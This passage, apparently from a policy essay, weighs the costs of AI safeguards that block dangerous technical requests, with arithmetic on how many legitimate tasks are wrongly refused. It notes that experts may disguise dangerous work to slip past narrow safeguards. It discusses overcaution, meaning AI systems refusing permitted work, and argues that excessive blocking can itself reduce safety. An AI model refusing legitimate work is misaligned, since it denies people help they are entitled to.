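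Each precaution makes legitimate work somewhat harder for people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose users ask a model for help with ten million legitimate technical tasks and 100 dangerous ones. A safeguard that blocks 90% of the dangerous tasks and 1% of the legitimate ones would stop 90 dangerous tasks and 100,000 legitimate ones, or about 1,100 legitimate tasks for each dangerous one. That might be justified if one of the 90 could start an epidemic, but might not be if they would mostly lead to minor thefts.

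An expert-only capability usually appears in a narrow kind of work, so developers can often aim safeguards at that work instead of a whole subject. If the safeguard applied to only 50,000 of the legitimate tasks and still caught the same 90 dangerous ones, it would wrongly block 500 legitimate tasks, or between five and six for each dangerous task caught. But experts are good at making dangerous work look like something else, so a narrow safeguard may catch fewer dangerous tasks.

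Too much caution can also reduce safety. A security team that can't use the best model may take longer to find a flaw that an attacker finds with another company's model. Long delays after every expert success would also give developers more reason to test badly. Developers could reduce this problem by starting with temporary restrictions while a second team checks whether less skilled people can repeat the result.

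Restrictions need review dates as much as rule-outs do, because a capability may turn out to be less dangerous than it first seemed, or defenders may fix the flaws it could exploit. When OpenAI announced the limits on Astra, it said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but gave no date.
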